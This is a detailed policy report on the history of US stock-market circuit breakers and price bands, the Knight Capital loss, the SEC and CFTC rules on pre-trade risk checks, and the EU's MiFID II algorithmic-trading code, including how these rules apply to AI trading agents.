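A smaller rule from the same period, the New York Stock Exchange's "collar," fared worse. It restricted trades that exploit price gaps between shares and index futures whenever the Dow moved 50 points in a day. Fifty points was about 2.5 percent of the index when the exchange proposed the rule in 1988 but 0.6 percent in October 1997. The Chicago Fed counted about 130 uses of the collar between 1990 and 1995 and about 310 in 1997 alone. A related rule held back computer-driven orders for five minutes when S&P 500 futures fell 12 points. The Chicago exchange had set a matching limit on the futures and later widened it to 15 points and then 25, but New York kept its threshold at 12.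 New York held back orders 37 times in 1997, and those orders never showed an imbalance large enough to justify halting trading in a stock.

### Two halts in one afternoon

On 27 October 1997 the Dow was down 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which triggered a half-hour trading halt. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points, which triggered a one-hour halt. Because the market normally closed at 4:00, that ended the day's trading.

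Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that the first halt was unnecessary. The Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945, brokers had few problems carrying out orders, and most traders spent the halt waiting for it to end. The early close could have done real damage on a day when many options expired, because firms could not have adjusted their positions.

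After putting off a proper fix for years, the exchanges now agreed on one in less than six months. From 15 April 1998 the triggers were falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent, which the exchanges converted into points every quarter. The length of each halt depended on the time of day, so that a moderate fall in the afternoon would not close the market early. A 10 percent fall after 2:30 p.m. would not stop trading.

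### The crash that the rule missed

On 6 May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes, an episode known as the flash crash. The fall did not reach the 10 percent trigger, and even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading after 2:30. The exchanges had introduced that time limit to avoid another early close like the one in 1997.

Some individual shares also fell much further than the index. According to the New York Stock Exchange's own history of the rule, set out in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021), about 14 percent of securities fell more than 10 percent below their 2:40 price, and some traded at one cent. A much smaller halt did operate at about 2:45, when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused S&P 500 futures for five seconds after a rapid 5 percent fall. Prices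 began to recover soon afterwards.

Within five weeks the SEC had approved pauses for single stocks. Trading in a covered stock stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. But a pause could begin only after somebody had traded at a bad price, and one mistyped order could stop trading in a healthy stock.

In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement, the limit up-limit down plan, which prevents the bad trade from happening. The SEC approved it in May 2012, and the exchanges began to phase it in from April 2013. During the regular trading day, it works like this:

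1. A computer averages the trades in a share over the previous five minutes. This average is the reference price.
2. It sets a band around the reference price. For most large companies' shares the band is 5 percent either way, and for most smaller ones it is 10 percent. Low-priced shares have wider bands.
3. Trading venues must prevent trades outside the band.
4. If the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best bid to buy rises to the top, the share enters a "limit state". Trading can continue inside the band, and the state ends if enough orders trade or move away.
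5. If the limit state lasts 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

If a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, the band runs from $95 to $105. If the average falls to $98, the band moves to between $93.10 and $102.90, so a share can fall a long way in a day without a pause as long as it falls gradually. The reference price moves only when the average has changed by at least 1 percent, so the band does not change with every trade.

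The exchanges rewrote the market-wide rule at the same time. The triggers became falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500, a broader index than the Dow, and the exchanges now recalculate them daily. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day. These triggers, too, took effect in April 2013, nearly three years after the crash.

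### Four halts in ten days

The new market-wide halts first operated in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. All four came from the 7 percent trigger:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

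On 16 March the trigger came one second after the opening bell, before most of the index's shares had even begun trading.

The exchanges studied the four halts and concluded that they had worked as intended. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices swung more than on other days but settled after trading resumed. This is good evidence that the halt mechanism works, but weaker evidence that the halts calmed the market, because nobody knows what would have happened without them and the exchanges were assessing their own rule.

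The review did find that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped its futures by hand about a minute after each halt began, and that about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. It also found that the futures hit their 5 percent overnight limit before three of the four halts, so for part of the night their prices could not show how far traders expected the market to fall. The exchange widened that limit to 7 percent in October 2020.

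The 7, 13 and 20 percent triggers started as a trial that the exchanges kept renewing. In July 2021 the New York Stock Exchange proposed making them permanent, and the SEC approved the change in March 2022.

| Change | When the fault was clear | When the change took effect | Delay | What forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers raised to 350 and 550 points | 1995 | Early 1997 | About two years | Pressure from regulators |
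| Percentage triggers | 1995 | April 1998 | About three years | The halts of October 1997 |
| Pauses for single stocks | May 2010 | June 2010 | Five weeks | The flash crash |
| Price bands, and triggers of 7, 13 and 20 percent | May 2010 | April 2013 | Nearly three years | The flash crash |
| Wider overnight limit on futures | March 2020 | October 2020 | Seven months | The halts of March 2020 |

The circuit-breaker rule changes too often to be called locked in. Thresholds are easy to change, and no large group depends on the old ones for its income, but between crises nobody has a pressing reason to change them. After the March 2020 halts, the exchanges' task force decided not to recommend changes unless it had seen something go wrong, because changes could have unintended consequences. This is sensible for any one review, but it means that a fault has to cause trouble before anyone fixes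 it.

A 2016 proposal met the same caution. A subcommittee advising the SEC recommended moving the first trigger from 7 percent back to 10 percent, arguing that halts might encourage selling. The exchanges left it at 7 percent, and after 2020 they argued that experience had shown the change was unnecessary.

### Do halts draw prices towards the trigger?

The subcommittee was worried about the magnet effect. If investors expect trading to stop when the market is down 7 percent, they may hurry to sell when it is down 6 percent and so help cause the halt.

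Its main evidence came from China. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year, China introduced a trading halt based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5 percent move stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended trading for the day. The market hit both thresholds that afternoon and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

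The American exchanges had already made a similar mistake in 1997, when their two triggers were also less than three percentage points apart and the upper one also closed the market. SEC staff wrote in 1998, 17 years before China's rule took effect, that the narrow gap may have added to the selling after the first halt.

China could correct its mistake within hours because one regulator oversaw the whole market and no one yet depended on the rule. An American exchange in the same position would have had to consult its rivals and two regulators.

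The evidence from 1997 is mixed. Before the first halt, the Dow came within seven points of the trigger at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, which is hard to reconcile with a strong magnet effect. After trading resumed, shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.10 percent a minute, compared with 0.03 percent a minute in the hour and a half before the halt. The gap between buying and selling prices was also about 50 percent wider than on a comparable day. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets thought this consistent with a magnet effect from the second trigger, but noted that a single event could not prove it. The market might have fallen just as quickly if no second halt had been possible.

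*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models a market with two groups of investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow. The optimists borrow to buy more shares, so a fall in the market costs them a larger fraction of their wealth. They normally limit their losses by selling as prices fall, but they cannot sell during a halt, and prices may fall further when trading resumes. They therefore reduce their holdings before the halt, and the more pessimistic investors will buy the shares only at a lower price.

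In the model, the possibility of a halt lowers share prices even before a crisis. Prices swing more sharply as they approach the trigger, which makes reaching it more likely. These effects don't require panic, because every investor in the model responds sensibly to the possibility that the market may close. Chen and colleagues found support for these predictions in intraday data from the American market. They also found that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. It does harm when people trade mainly to share risk, but can do good when they trade mainly on mistaken beliefs, because it prevents some trades they would regret.

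The New York Stock Exchange argued that there was no magnet effect in March 2020, because on all four days the market kept falling after the halt and settled at levels unrelated to 7 or 13 percent. But a magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt, and three of these halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little earlier trading to examine. The exchange's view is better supported by 11 March, when the index fell as much as 6.07 percent and then turned back.

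Little more data is available. The exchange counted only 16 days since 1962 on which the S&P 500 fell at least 7 percent from its previous close. The model gives good reason to expect some magnet effect, but nobody can say with confidence how large it is at the current triggers.

### Price bands for the night

Until December 2026, investors could trade American shares in the middle of the night only on private venues. The main exchanges first opened for overnight trading at 9 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 December, the Associated Press reported in *Wall Street was up all night as 1st day of 23-hour trading* (2026). They now close only at weekends, on holidays and for an hour each weekday evening.

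The exchanges prepared for this by amending the limit up-limit down plan. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued in August, extends price bands to the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The overnight bands are simpler than the daytime ones and use two reference prices, the share's official closing price and its last trade before 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20 percent below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20 percent above the higher.

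Suppose a share closes at $100, the company then reports poor results, and the price is $90 at 7:45 p.m. The overnight band runs from $72 to $120 until 4 a.m. Venues reject orders outside it, but trading does not pause automatically. If too many orders fall outside the band, the listing exchange can stop trading in the share. The share then stays closed for the rest of the night, because the exchanges doubt that a reopening auction would attract enough buyers and sellers.

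Low-priced shares can move by a larger percentage, because the limits for any share that closes at $1 or more must be at least $3 from the reference prices. A share that closes at $10 can therefore fall to $7, and one that closes at $2 effectively has no lower limit, since $3 less would be below zero. The market-wide halts do not help at night either, as they operate only during the regular trading day.

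Overnight trading certainly started on schedule, and the bands very probably did too, although the first reports do not confirm this. The SEC's order gave 6 December as the expected start, subject to some changes in the systems that distribute prices. Two days before the launch, the New York Stock Exchange's product chief said that the session would have 20 percent limits (EconoTimes, *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits*, 2026). Neither the Associated Press report nor Randall's longer account, *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets* (2026), mentions the limits.

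This time the exchanges wrote a safeguard before anything had gone wrong on their own markets. The exchange MEMX was already asking its members in July 2025 whether the bands should cover overnight trading. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), filed on behalf of all the exchanges, calls the safeguard a "precautionary measure".

The exchanges borrowed most of the design from the private venues, including the 20 percent figure and the decision not to use automatic pauses, partly because traders already knew these features. They left the calculation to the listing exchanges because the companies that distribute prices were busy with other upgrades. Overnight trading could begin before the amendment was in place.

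The exchanges' evidence for the 20 percent limit is thin. They looked at past trading on Blue Ocean, which has handled about 85 percent of overnight volume, and estimated that the bands would affect less than 0.1 percent of it. But Blue Ocean already rejects orders more than 20 percent from its own reference price, so its trade records cannot show how many people wanted to trade beyond that limit. Nasdaq acknowledges this in its filing and counts trades beyond 18 percent as a substitute.

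Nobody sent the SEC a comment on the amendment. But six weeks after the approval, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026) reported that participants at an SEC roundtable feared such limits could leave shares trading at unrealistic values. For example, if bad news at midnight justified a 40 percent fall, the share could not trade below its limit until 4 a.m., and anyone who bought at the limit would be overpaying.

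The exchanges expect to replace the overnight bands by the end of 2027, after studying how they work. The new bands would probably move with the market, as the daytime bands do, and might be narrower. This is a good time to make such changes, since Randall reports that overnight trading accounted for only about 0.8 percent of the value of American share trading in the second quarter of 2026. But the exchanges don't have to act. The overnight bands stay in force until replaced, unlike the 2012 triggers, which would have lapsed without renewal. The 1988 rule also came with a plan for regular reviews, but its triggers did not change for more than eight years.

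Limit up-limit down is one reason for more optimism, because it has a standing committee of exchanges that publishes regular reports on the bands. The exchanges have amended the plan 27 times since 2012, although many amendments were routine, such as extensions of the trial period.

### When many agents run the same model

In April 2025, the Bank of England gave a reason to expect a new kind of stress. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* report on AI warned that firms using similar AI models to trade could come to hold similar positions and react the same way to bad news, making a fall in prices worse. This could happen without collusion, because many firms rely on the same few models or the same data.

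Suppose 100 funds each have a 50 percent chance of selling on a piece of bad news. If they decide independently, between 40 and 60 of them will sell about 96 percent of the time, and there will usually be plenty of funds left to buy. If all 100 follow one model, either none of them sell or all of them do. The average number of sellers is 50 in both cases, but with one model there is a 50 percent chance that no fund is left to buy.

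In 1987, many large investors tried to limit losses through portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling index futures as prices fell. The Brady task force found that this selling played a large part in that year's stock market crash.

Nobody seems to have tested how trading halts would affect AI agents that share a model, so any answer has to be inferred from how halts work. A halt helps if new buyers arrive during it. Agents that read the same news with the same model would probably reach the same conclusion after a 15-minute halt as before it, so the buyers would have to come from elsewhere. The magnet effect, in which traders sell early because they expect a halt, might also be stronger. The triggers are public, and agents could work out more consistently than human traders that they should sell before a halt, with every copy of the model selling at about the same moment.

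A halt gives the people responsible for the agents time to check what the agents are doing and switch them off. Most traders had little use for a half-hour break in 1997, but a firm whose software has sent thousands of orders in a few minutes would have more to check. The price bands used at night don't provide this break, because trading continues at the limit unless the listing exchange intervenes. Fewer people are also likely to be watching at night.

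## American rules for automated trading: one adopted, one withdrawn

A pre-trade risk check is an automatic test that can block an order before it reaches the market, whereas a circuit breaker acts after prices have moved. In the 2010s both American market regulators tried to make pre-trade checks compulsory. The SEC adopted a rule for the stock market just over nine months after proposing it. The CFTC worked on its version for futures for nearly seven years and then withdrew it.

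### Orders under a broker's name

Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so a hedge fund that wants to trade there sends its orders under a broker's identification code. Usually the orders pass through the broker's systems first. By 2010 some brokers also let clients send orders straight to the exchange, and in some cases nobody checked them. Traders called this "naked" access. It saved clients time and money. The broker was legally responsible for every trade under its code, but it might not know what its clients were doing, and some brokers took the client's word that it had its own controls.

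The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) calculates that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would in two minutes place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The SEC's remedy was Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. Any broker with access to an exchange or a private trading venue must run these checks before an order goes out:

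| Check | What the broker's system must do |
|---|---|
| Credit and capital | Reject orders that would take a client over its credit limit, or the broker over its own capital limit |
| Price and size | Reject obvious mistakes, such as an order for 2 shares at $2,000 from someone who meant 2,000 shares at $2 |
| Duplicates | Reject orders that look like accidental repeats |
| Legal requirements | Reject orders that would break rules on, for example, trading halts |
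| Restrictions | Reject orders in securities that the client or the broker may not trade |
| Access | Admit only people and accounts that the broker has approved |

The credit check counts orders sent, not just completed trades, because a fast program can commit a client to far more than it can afford before anybody adds up the trades. A broker may count an order at less than its full value if a reasonable model shows that the order will probably never trade. The rule sets no numerical limits. Each broker chooses limits that are "reasonably designed" for its business, reviews them at least once a year, and has its chief executive certify that they comply.

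The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It can buy the software from an outside supplier, but not from the client or the client's affiliates, and the client cannot adjust the limits. The SEC reasoned that the client would otherwise be policing itself. Under a narrow exception, a client that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better can take over some of the legal checks by written contract, although the first broker stays responsible. Several commenters wanted exchanges to run some of the checks for everybody. The SEC let brokers use the exchanges' tools but kept the brokers responsible for the checks.

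These two requirements ended naked access. An order that goes to the exchange without the broker's checks now breaks the rule, however good the client's own checks are.

The rule met little resistance. Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported its aim, and the commissioners adopted it unanimously, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rule Regarding Risk Management Controls for Broker-Dealers*. They had proposed it in January 2010, before the flash crash that May, so the crash did not prompt the rule, though it can only have helped its adoption. The SEC estimated that the rule would cover 1,375 brokers and that most of them already had pre-trade checks. It put the average cost of upgrading a broker's technology at about $35,000 if an outside firm did the work. Two commenters thought buying suitable systems would cost over $1 million or $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its figure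 was an average and that most brokers were already close to complying. The burden fell mainly on brokers that relied on naked access and on their fastest clients. Because brokers were already registered and answered for these orders, the SEC did not need to supervise any new kind of firm.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Brokers had to start complying in July 2011, and the last requirements took effect that November. Eight months later, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million in a morning. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to SMARS, a router that split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market.

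1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter that told it to stop once the market had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one. Knight did not require a second technician to check.
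4. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not normally review such emails, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
5. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. With no working counter, the server kept sending child orders for parents that the market had already filled.
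6. Engineers looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, so those servers started running Power Peg too.
7. After about 45 minutes Knight stopped the orders. From 212 customer orders it had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion that it did not have.

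It also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10 percent.

The SEC found that Knight broke the rule because it checked orders before they reached its router, SMARS, but did not adequately check the orders SMARS sent out. Comparing the orders entering and leaving the router would have exposed the fault. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit was not linked to any system that could stop orders. Knight built up unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at that limit would probably have acted almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on staff to watch a screen that did not display the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy.

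Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied it. The review mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed they worked. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices, and the firm fixed that one system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

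The rule required the right check, and Knight did not have it. This suggests that the rule's content was sound, but it reflects less well on letting each firm judge its own compliance, since the SEC acted only after the loss. Ending naked access did not help here either, because the faulty program belonged to the broker. Knight paid $12 million, a small sum compared with its trading loss, to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had a strong financial reason to install the missing check and still had not done so, which weakens the argument that self-interest makes such rules unnecessary. Several people made roughly that argument about futures.

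### The CFTC's attempt

Rule 15c3-5 covers securities such as shares and options on them, but not futures. In 2013, after the flash crash and Knight's loss, the CFTC published a concept release, a document used to gather views before proposing a rule. It contained more than 120 questions, according to *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The CFTC then proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in December 2015, with the support of every commissioner.

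The proposal would have required pre-trade checks at the trading firm, its futures broker and the exchange, and set standards for testing trading programs. Some firms that traded only for themselves would have had to register with the CFTC, and registered firms would have had to give it their source code on request, without a subpoena. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the proposal drew 54 comment letters, and 19 more after a public meeting in June 2016, all of which expressed concern.

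In November 2016 the CFTC issued a milder supplement. It reduced the three layers of checks to two and limited new registration to firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average. Staff could still obtain source code without a subpoena, but only if the commissioners approved. Commenters sent another 27 letters, complaining that the proposal was still too detailed, duplicated existing checks and cost more than it was worth. The CFTC took no further step until June 2020, when it voted 3–2 to withdraw the entire proposal.

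| | SEC market access rule | Regulation AT | CFTC risk principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Brokers | Trading firms, futures brokers and exchanges | Exchanges |
| New registration | No | Yes, for some trading firms | No |
| Source code without a subpoena | No | Yes | No |
| Detail | Types of check | Types of check, at two or three points | Aims only |
| Outcome | In force since 2011 | Withdrawn in 2020 | In force since 2021 |

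### Registration, source code and a fixed list

Registration in the futures industry has mostly applied to firms that hold customers' money or arrange their trades. Opponents of Regulation AT objected that a firm trading its own money does neither. Supporters answered that one firm's mistake can disrupt a market for everybody. Berkovitz (2020) argued in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Proposed Rules for Electronic Trading* that orders start at trading firms, some of them in nearly autonomous systems, so effective controls must include those firms. This is a good argument for checks at the trading firm but a weaker one for registration, since the SEC had already shown that a regulator can impose checks on a client's orders by putting the duty on the broker.

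The source-code provision was harder to defend. A trading firm's code is often its most valuable property, and a subpoena lets the firm challenge a demand before handing anything over. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, in a statement that the CFTC (2020) published with the withdrawal, called the provision "likely unconstitutional". Knight's case shows why a regulator might want code, since trading records would have shown millions of orders but not the reused flag or the missing counter. However, the SEC found those faults in an ordinary enforcement investigation, where it can issue subpoenas, so the case does not show that a regulator needs to get code without one. By 2020 neither commissioner who voted against withdrawal was defending the provision. Berkovitz conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far", and Rostin Behnam argued that a few unpopular ideas were no reason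 to discard the rest.

Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman, had a different objection, which concerned lock-in. He said that Regulation AT would have "frozen in time" a list of controls drawn up in 2015. Futures volumes had since grown by more than half, and he expected a fixed list to fall further behind as technology changed. Behnam replied that the CFTC had described Regulation AT as principles-based too, and that some commenters had thought it too loose. He added that if a rule is so vague that firms cannot tell what it requires, the regulator can decide after an accident that it required whatever was missing.

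### Three principles for exchanges

In December 2020 the CFTC adopted three short principles in place of Regulation AT, by a vote of 4–1 according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Electronic Trading Rules* (2020). They apply to futures exchanges, which had until July 2021 to comply:

- An exchange must have rules for its traders that aim to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading.
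- It must put every electronic order through its own pre-trade checks, with the same aim.
- It must promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption.

An exchange complies if its rules and checks are "reasonably designed", and the CFTC decides whether they are. Most trading firms and exchanges that commented were in favour. Better Markets and Americans for Financial Reform, two groups that campaign for stricter financial regulation, objected that exchanges have conflicts of interest and that the CFTC was deferring to them too much. The CFTC answered in *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) that principles can be enforced, and cited a 2019 case in which it had charged a clearinghouse with breaking similar ones.

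A more basic criticism is that the principles change nothing. Behnam noted that they were three sentences long, compared with more than six pages for Regulation AT, and that the CFTC thought exchanges might already comply. He voted against the principles in June and again in December. Berkovitz, who voted for them, also doubted in June that they would have any practical effect. The CFTC had strengthened the text by December. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, thought the requirement for exchanges to write rules for traders might be the most useful part. He left open the possibility of more detailed rules later.

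In autumn 2019, the volume of data from activity in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on interest rates, rose tenfold. The exchange was already able to raise its penalties for excessive messages and cut off repeat offenders, and it did both. Behnam thought the exchange had acted properly but that a CFTC rule requiring limits in advance could have prevented the surge. Supporters and opponents of such a rule could both cite the episode, because the exchange fixed the problem but only after it had happened.

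### Why Regulation AT failed

One explanation for Regulation AT's withdrawal is that firms and exchanges had already built their own controls. The CFTC said in 2021 that exchanges were dealing with most, if not all, of the risks. It listed price limits, kill switches (which cancel a trading system's open orders and stop it sending more) and tools that cancel a trader's orders when its connection drops. But the SEC had found much the same among brokers in 2010 and saw it as a reason to adopt its rule, because a rule that most firms already meet costs little and makes the few others comply. Existing controls gave opponents of Regulation AT a good argument, but did not decide the outcome by themselves.

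The source-code dispute may instead explain why Regulation AT failed. It took up much of the debate, and the commission spent most of 2016 revising its proposal, issuing the supplement in the month of the presidential election. Without the source-code provision, the proposal might have become a rule before then. But the commissioners who withdrew Regulation AT could have dropped that provision and kept the detailed checks, and they rejected those as well.

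The change of majority fits the timing best. The 2015 proposal passed unanimously, but the supplement passed only 2–1, and J. Christopher Giancarlo, who voted against it, became acting chairman in January 2017. In 2020, three Republicans voted for withdrawal and two Democrats voted against. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2020), Berkovitz said at the December meeting that elections had consequences. Yet Behnam himself chaired the CFTC from 2021 until January 2025 and did not bring Regulation AT back. If the majority had been the only obstacle, he would probably have tried to revive at least part of it, unless he had more urgent business.

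The likeliest account combines all three. The source-code dispute delayed the rule until the majority changed, the new majority did not want it, and by the time Democrats ran the commission again, the exchanges' controls and the new principles had made it look less necessary. This is a reading of a few votes and dates, and better evidence could overturn it:

- **Drafts from 2016 and 2017.** If the staff had prepared a version without source code and the commissioners still refused it, the dispute was not decisive.
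- **The 100 comment letters.** Somebody could sort them by whether the writer would have accepted the checks without registration and source code.
- **Dates of the controls.** The Futures Industry Association, a trade group, began publishing recommended safeguards in April 2010, before the flash crash and well before the concept release. If most firms and exchanges also installed theirs before 2013, the controls were an independent cause. If they did so afterwards, the threat of a rule may have produced them, and the withdrawn proposal achieved part of its purpose.
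- **Behnam's reasons.** His papers might show whether he thought the rule unnecessary, unwinnable or just less pressing than other work.

Lock-in is too strong a word here. The CFTC could have acted alone in 2016 and still can, since a majority of commissioners can propose a new rule at any time. But they would have to start the procedure again and persuade firms that have spent years building systems around the exchanges' requirements.

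### What applies to an AI agent that trades futures

A developer whose AI agent trades futures with the developer's own money does not have to register with the CFTC merely because software places the orders, and can keep the source code private unless the CFTC obtains a subpoena. The CFTC's principles do not bind the developer directly, but Schulte Roth & Zabel's *CFTC Actions on Automated Trading* (2020) pointed out that they can affect all traders through the exchanges. An exchange may limit how many messages the agent sends, or require tests before the agent connects. CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchanges, forbids traders to recklessly send messages that could disrupt its systems. The principles cover all electronic orders, whether a person or a program enters them, so nobody has to decide whether an AI agent counts as an algorithm.

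A developer who trades for other people faces more rules. Firms that hold customers' money or give paid advice on futures may have to register, as they did before Regulation AT. In November 2026 the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, said platforms offering derivatives to American retail customers must register as exchanges or work through a licensed one, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Retail Derivatives Platforms Need Licenses or Partners* (2026). The CFTC held a forum a month earlier on whether and how its rules should apply to autonomous agents.

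Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a check on the size of each order would have found nothing unusual. Only somebody who could compare the outgoing orders with what customers had asked for could have seen the mistake. A futures exchange cannot make that comparison for an AI agent, because it sees the agent's orders but not its instructions. Regulation AT would have required checks closer to the trading firm, where somebody can see both. Under the principles, whether a developer has to make that comparison depends on what the exchange requires.

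## European algorithmic trading rules: a detailed code and its definitions

European law already requires most of the checks that Regulation AT would have brought to American futures trading. A firm in the European Union that uses trading algorithms must test them, check its orders before sending them, monitor its trading in real time and be able to cancel all its open orders at once. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. The rules predate AI agents, so firms and regulators now have to work out how each duty applies to software that changes often and can give different answers to the same question.

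### From guidelines to a code

European regulators began with guidelines on automated trading, which applied from May 2012. The guidelines came from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators. They covered testing, pre-trade checks and real-time monitoring, but a national regulator could decline to follow them if it explained why.

Germany went further on its own with its High-Frequency Trading Act of May 2013, which required fast traders to get a licence even if they traded only their own money. Firms also had to mark the orders that algorithms generated and identify the algorithm responsible. The German parliament kept its definition of algorithmic trading close to the one in a 2011 draft of the EU law that followed.

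That law was MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive. The EU adopted it in May 2014 and applied it from January 2018, a year later than planned because the data systems it needed were not ready. The detailed duties are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which is binding although it is known as RTS 6, for "regulatory technical standard". ESMA wrote the draft, and its stakeholder group chose not to comment because the subject was so technical, according to the European Commission (2016).

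In 2013 Germany could have rewritten its definition of algorithmic trading alone. Since January 2018 any change to it has needed a new EU law, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve. RTS 6 is easier to change because ESMA can draft an amendment and the Commission can adopt it unless the Parliament or the governments object.

### Three programs and one definition

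MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically sets "individual parameters of orders" with "limited or no human intervention". These include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to handle it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a market, confirm them or process completed trades.

A fund that wants to buy 100,000 shares might use a program that splits the purchase into 100 orders of 1,000 and sends one every four minutes. A person chose the share and the total, and the program follows a fixed timetable, but this counts as algorithmic trading because the program sets the size and timing of each order. A router that only picks the exchange does not count. Knight Capital's router would have counted because it split customers' orders into smaller ones.

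A language model that proposes trades for a person to approve is harder to classify. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) bases the classification on what the software decides. If the model only tells a trader that a company looks cheap, and the trader chooses the quantity and price and places the order by hand, this is not algorithmic trading. If the model fills in the order and the trader clicks "approve", this is algorithmic trading, because an algorithm still set the parameters.

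The directive's wording leaves room for a firm to argue that a trader who studies every proposal for an hour provides more than "limited" human intervention, and ESMA's briefing is not binding. But RTS 6 supports ESMA's reading, because it exempts from testing programs that decide what to buy or sell but leave a person to carry out the order by non-automated means. These programs would not need an exemption if a person's involvement were enough to take them outside the definition.

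The European rules plainly cover an agent that trades on its own. ESMA's briefing also covers the common arrangement in which a machine-learning model produces a signal and an ordinary program turns it into orders.

The duties fall on investment firms and on other members of a trading venue, whoever wrote the software. A firm that rents a model from an AI company remains fully responsible for complying with RTS 6, and ESMA expects it to be able to stop the trading without the supplier's consent. Some firms give clients direct electronic access, which lets them send orders to a market under the firm's trading code. The firm must run its own checks on those orders and keep sole control of the limits, much as a broker must under the American market access rule. If the client is not an investment firm, the firm providing access is solely responsible for the client's compliance.

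### Testing software that varies

These are the main duties in RTS 6:

| Duty | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Check, away from live trading, that a program does not behave in unintended ways and still works in stressed markets; set limits on its markets, orders and positions before using it |
| Material changes | Have somebody designated by senior management review each change, and record what changed, when, and who made and approved it |
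| Annual self-assessment | Review every program and control, and test that systems can handle twice the busiest volumes of the past six months |
| Pre-trade checks | Block orders that break limits on price, value, size or number of messages; switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a member of staff switches it back on |
| Real-time monitoring | Have both the trader in charge and an independent risk team watch the trading, with alerts within five seconds |
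| Kill switch | Be able to cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately, and know which program and which trader or client is behind each one |

Testing is the hardest of these to apply to a language model. A conventional program that handles a simulated crash correctly will normally do so again, but a model that varies its answers might not. Suppose an agent mishandles a certain situation once in every 1,000 attempts. A firm would have to run the test about 3,000 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault. If the agent meets that situation 500 times a day, the chance of at least one mistake each day is nearly 40 percent.

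RTS 6 does not say how many times to run a test. A firm could run each scenario once, record a pass and believe it had complied. A strict supervisor could object that one run cannot show that such a model "does not behave in an unintended manner", as the regulation requires. Both readings are possible, so how much testing the rule requires depends on the supervisor.

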